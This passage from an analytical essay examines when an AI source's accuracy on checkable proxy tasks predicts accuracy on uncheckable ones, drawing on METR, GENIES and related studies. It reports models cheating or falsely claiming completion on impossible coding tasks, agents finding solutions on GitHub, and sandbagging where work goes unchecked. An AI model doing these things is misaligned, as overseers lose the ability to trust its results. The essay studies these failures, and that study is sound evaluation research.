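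Yet computer scientists do infer equal difficulty from indistinguishability when they plant solutions. Suppose somebody shuffles equal numbers of planted and unplanted problems, and a solver succeeds on a share p₁ of the planted ones and p₂ of the others. Guessing "planted" whenever the solver succeeds, and "unplanted" whenever it fails, is then right with probability

½p₁ + ½(1 − p₂) = ½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2

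If no method can tell the two kinds of problem apart with more than 55% accuracy, the solver's success rates on them cannot differ by more than ten points. This limit holds because anyone can see whether the solver found a solution and use that to guess which kind of problem it was given.

Nobody can check whether an answer to a target task is correct. A program that tries to tell proxy tasks from target tasks may be right only 55% of the time because it fails to detect the feature that matters, such as whether a proof exists. The ten-point limit then does not apply, and the source's accuracy may differ greatly between the two sets even though they look alike.

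If the source can't tell the two sets of tasks apart, that can give some assurance that it takes equal care over both. The people who rigged the *Time* poll typed only the word they believed reCAPTCHA would check, and AI models can sometimes tell tasks apart too. In several of METR's 2025 runs, the agent found the human solution on GitHub, the website that hosts the code, so it could learn both that the issue had been solved and how. METR excluded those runs. In Epoch AI's tests in January 2026, some models gave up early on problems they recognised as open.

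A test can also reveal its purpose by accident. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI agent building a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal) might name the file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Removing such obvious labels may not be enough to hide the purpose, because models can identify who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a human reviewer to look for.

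Models also behave differently when a task is impossible, whether or not they recognise this at the start. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task 29% of the time. An open problem may also be impossible, so a model's honesty on solvable proxies could be a poor guide to its honesty on the targets.

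A tester can measure some of this effect using tasks with known answers. In half of the runs, the instructions could say that an expert will grade the answer, and in the other half, that nobody will be able to grade it. If the model is right 80% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second, its usual score probably overstates its accuracy on unchecked work. A small difference would be less informative, because the model may not treat the instructions as true.

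### The source did well on tasks that became checkable later

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could judge an expert's record, since judging it seems to require the same expertise. One of his examples was the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Laypeople in 2001 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it is. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can conclude that the person's method is reliable, even if the layperson doesn't understand it.

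Luck is a poor explanation for repeated success when there are many possible answers. Goldman mentions a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines. A doctor who repeatedly picks one that works is very unlikely to be guessing.

These are bridging cases, and the argument from them runs as follows:

1. The source answered some target tasks when nobody could check them.
2. Those tasks have since become checkable, and the source was right about as often as on the proxies.
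3. The tasks that remain uncheckable do not differ from these in any way that affects accuracy.
4. So the source is about as accurate on the remaining targets as on the proxies.

Bridging cases are better evidence than ordinary proxies because they were target tasks when the source answered them. But a source that does well on the questions that become checkable may do worse on the rest. An astronomer could be right about every eclipse, which can be checked on the predicted date, and still be wrong about the fate of the universe. Suppose a model answers 100 target questions, 20 later become checkable, and it was right on 15 of those. Its accuracy on those 20 is 75%, but its accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

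Comparing the model's accuracy across waiting times is one way to examine this. If the model was right on 85% of the questions that became checkable within a year, 75% of those that took two years and 65% of those that took three, it has probably done worse still on the questions nobody has settled. If its accuracy barely changes with the wait, the third premise becomes more believable. OpenConjecture could provide such data, because its models have proposed 125 answers that no expert had checked, and mathematicians will presumably settle some of those conjectures over the next few years.

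But by then, few people will be using the same models. Goldman argued that once laypeople have verified one expert, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people that expert trained. A developer could make a similar case for a model's successor, but the case would be weaker if the successor had learned from different data or with different rewards. Unlike a human expert, an old model can be kept unchanged and retested alongside the new one. If the two do equally well on fresh proxies, the old model's record is at least some evidence about the new model.

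### The source did well on many different proxies

Rocket launches are expensive, so aerospace engineers first test parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has proposed similar tests for AI using *testbeds*, problems that resemble making AI safe but are much easier to grade. For example, one could judge whether developers could make a model honest on questions beyond human ability by testing whether they can make honesty carry over from questions that ten-year-olds can judge to questions that only people with PhDs can judge.

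Clymer's proposal changes what the test is about. A testbed measures how well developers' tools work, and only indirectly whether a particular system is safe. He also recommends varying everything that isn't part of the analogy, such as the subject, because a tool that works on only one subject may depend on something peculiar to it. The argument is then:

1. A method works on many proxies that differ from one another in many ways.
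2. If it depended on something that the targets lack, it would have failed on some of those proxies.
3. So it will probably work on the targets.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 pairs of datasets to study this using reward models. A reward model predicts which of two responses better follows an instruction, and developers use it to train other models. They trained each reward model on one dataset in a pair and tested it on the other. Some of the results looked remarkable for 2023. A model trained to judge answers to Python programming tasks was right on 84% of US history questions, where guessing would score 50%. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, was right on 75% of much harder ones.

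The researchers then wrote examples to find out what the models had learned. The models usually preferred the response that read more like ordinary internet text, as measured by perplexity. This preference partly explained why they succeeded across such different subjects. When an instruction mentioned a $100 prize for answering incorrectly, the models often chose the wrong response, as if predicting what a person who wanted the money would write.

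Clymer and colleagues collected the 15 hardest pairs into a benchmark and tried several training methods that might do better. On six of the 15, these methods still scored close to chance or below it. Dozens of varied proxies shared a feature that made the models look better at following instructions than they were.

Many successes are much weaker evidence that a method works on the targets if they all come from one shared feature. Suppose each success is twice as likely if the method works on the targets as if it does not. Five independent successes multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise a confidence of 50% to 97%. If one shared feature produced all five, they count as a single success, and confidence rises only to 67%. Goldman made the same point about experts, arguing that a disciple who would repeat a guru's opinion whether it was true or false adds no evidence to the guru's word.

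Variety is more useful when the builder deliberately chooses proxies that don't all share the same features. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In that study, AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten unwanted behaviours in small models, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, an agent tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks with different designs. For example, to test whether a model would help with harmful requests, one benchmark added a string of text designed to defeat the model's training, another used role-play, and another reworded the request.

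The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of their progress on each benchmark, so an agent gained little from a trick that worked on only one design. If a method closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its overall score would be 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. If it made no progress on one benchmark, its overall score would be zero.

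For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to open-ended audits in which an AI system tried to provoke the behaviour over several turns of conversation. In those audits, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every behaviour. The results did not generalise when agents optimised a single benchmark.

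This is evidence that success on narrow tests can carry over to more open-ended ones. It is also a better result than Anthropic got when it tried its agents' best weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4. But Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that people already knew how to measure, and the audits had a grader too. They present their work as safer to automate than tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors through. Their benchmarks cannot show whether the same variety would help with those tasks.

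### The circularity objection

Bowkis and colleagues describe a problem that affects all of these arguments. They discuss *training proxies*, which are easily graded tasks that developers use to train a model in the hope that the skill carries over to tasks nobody can grade. To find out whether it has carried over, developers must either grade the model on the true task or have a theory of generalisation that predicts the outcome without grading it. If they could grade the true task, they would have much less need for a proxy. Developers who use proxies to test a model have the same two options.

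A theory does not completely remove the difficulty, because researchers can test it only on tasks they can grade. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can grade only the first two. Researchers could train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and treat the result as evidence about level 3.

A model could get a good result because it learned to give correct answers or because it learned to give answers that people judge to be correct. Where people judge well, these are the same answers, so results at levels 1 and 2 cannot show which the model learned. At level 3, its accuracy could be very different depending on which it learned.

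Sandwiching can distinguish between the two explanations at level 2 if experts can judge the model's work there but the people who train it cannot. A model that has only learned to please its trainers will do badly when the experts grade it. Researchers can then look for training methods that don't produce such a model. Using those methods at level 3 still requires assuming that what worked with weak judges and level 2 problems will work with expert judges and level 3 problems.

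Bridging cases escape the circle for the tasks that become checkable, because somebody eventually grades the true task. They can test the method of prediction as well as the model. Suppose a tester uses proxies to predict that 70% of a batch of answers will turn out to be right, publishes the prediction, and waits for the answers to be graded. One accurate prediction could be luck, but if such predictions have been accurate for ten batches in a row, there is good reason to trust the next one, at least for tasks of the same kind.

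For tasks that never become checkable, bridging cases are only another set of proxies. There is no more direct evidence that accuracy carries over to these tasks from ones checkable in five years than from ones checkable now. Waiting can also be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with judging whether an advanced AI system is safe, where a mistake might come to light only after the system was deployed and caused a catastrophe.

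Putting more resources into grading is a better solution where possible, because grading a random sample of the targets removes the need for a match. Bowkis and colleagues discuss *scalable oversight*, which could extend grading to harder questions by splitting each one into parts that people can judge. They doubt that existing methods are good enough, because some parts would still require difficult judgements, and the uncertainties in different parts may be related in ways that are hard to track.

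The circularity objection does not make proxies worthless, because every prediction about something unobserved assumes that it resembles what people have observed. Astronomers can confidently predict the eclipses of 2130 because their theory explains why the same laws will apply and has correctly predicted so many earlier eclipses. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a language model's accuracy changes from one kind of task to another. They have scattered results, including some, like those of GENIES, in which the obvious prediction was wrong.

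### When being checkable is itself the difference

Matching proxies and targets on every other feature would still fail if checkability itself affected accuracy. It might, because developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, such as coding and mathematics problems, where a reliable training signal is easy to produce. Tasks without such a signal get less training of this kind, or training based on human opinion.

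*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If this is right, AI's score on verifiable tasks will overstate its accuracy on the open-ended tasks they stand in for, even when people find both equally hard.

METR has measured part of this gap by grading the same AI-written code with automated tests, as benchmarks usually do, and with reviews by maintainers. Maintainers are the people responsible for an open-source project, and they decide whether to accept proposed changes, called pull requests.

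| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 18, from two projects | 95, from three projects |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Who reviewed the code | METR's researchers | Four active maintainers |
| AI-written changes reviewed | 15 | 296 |
| Result | 38% of runs passed the tests, but no reviewed change was acceptable as it stood | Acceptance was 24 points below the test score, after an adjustment |

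The earlier result was less bad than it sounds. Only four of the 15 changes METR reviewed had passed the tests, and finding none of those four acceptable is consistent with a true acceptance rate as high as 60%. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of these four acceptable, whereas the original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per issue.

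For the larger study, METR (2026) did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written the code. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided all acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Without this adjustment, the average gap would have been 35 points instead of 24. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

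Both scores are for the same answers to the same tasks, so harder tasks cannot explain this gap. The tests and the maintainers had different standards for a correct answer. Maintainers rejected some answers over style or project rules, but rejected others because the code failed to fix the problem or broke something else. A claim of a match therefore has to specify who or what decides that an answer is correct, as well as which source is answering.

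Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has warned that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR checked for this by having maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and found acceptable solutions for only one of 27 issues. The models also had a single attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after feedback. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models could do.

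METR's data are much stronger evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When the researchers included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Kapoor and colleagues also rely on their own experiments with AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a design similar to First Proof's. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

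The agents completed the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested these ideas on small, artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of their budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

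Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Blind peer review would have avoided this bias but added a lot of noise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, one would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Here the reviewers were confident, and the papers' faults were fairly plain.

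It is less clear that the agents failed because nobody could check the work. During the project they sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the authors did. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They had a usable check and still did poorly, which suggests planning and judgement were at least part of the problem.

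Open-ended tasks can also have outcomes that are easy to check. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, needing human help only once, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. There are many ways to build and submit an app, but anyone can see whether it appears in the store. If agents do well on open-ended tasks with a clear outcome and badly on those without one, checkability probably explains the difference. One app and two research papers are too few to tell, especially since the research was also much harder than the app.

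### Errors that reviewers miss

Training on human feedback can make a model's remaining mistakes harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose a model makes 100 conspicuous errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, most of the remaining errors will be subtle.

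| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 90 |
| All errors | 200 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 100 | 18 |

The number of errors that reviewers report falls by 82%, while the real number falls by only half. Reviewers caught half of all errors before the training and catch 18% after it, so someone who still assumed a detection rate of 50% would estimate 36 errors in work that contained 100. Planting more errors like the old ones would not correct this estimate, because the reviewers would still catch half of those.

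On tasks with an answer key, graders catch subtle errors as well as obvious ones, so training can reduce both. Even without any intention to deceive, the same model could therefore improve steadily on the proxies while its errors on the targets became harder to see.

### Models that hold back where nobody can check

A model might also perform below its ability on some tasks, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Carlsmith hypothesizes that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do a task it is capable of, as long as people can check whether it has done the task and the model is not vastly superhuman.

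Carlsmith's example is a computer that its owners do not know how to hack, and that shows a picture of a blue banana only if somebody has hacked it. The owners can't demonstrate a successful attack, but they can recognise one and reward the model for it. Carlsmith is unsure whether the hypothesis is true. If a model never makes a successful attempt, its trainers have nothing to reward, and they would not know what else to train it to do.

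If the hypothesis is true, a low score on a proxy task after thorough training would usually mean that the model lacks the ability. The same doesn't hold for the target tasks, because when nobody can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, training can only reward answers for looking good. A model could then do its best on every proxy and hold back on every target, though not necessarily deliberately. Carlsmith mentions 2022 work by Perez and colleagues, who discuss models giving worse answers to users who seem less able to judge them.

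If a model held back only on tasks people can't check, most of the arguments for a match would fail. A common origin would not help if the model could tell which tasks people had solved. More varied proxies would not help either, since all of them are checkable. Even bridging cases could mislead if the model could predict which of its answers people could later check and took more care over those.

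Hiding which answers will be checked is a more direct defence, although it doesn't measure difficulty. Where grading is possible but expensive, the tester can choose which answers to grade at random after the model has given them, so the model cannot know which ones to take care over. A tester can't do this with open conjectures, but can mix them with conjectures whose solutions are unpublished, as analysts mix seed questions with targets. A model that could not tell the two apart would have to hold back on both or neither, and holding back on both would lower its score.
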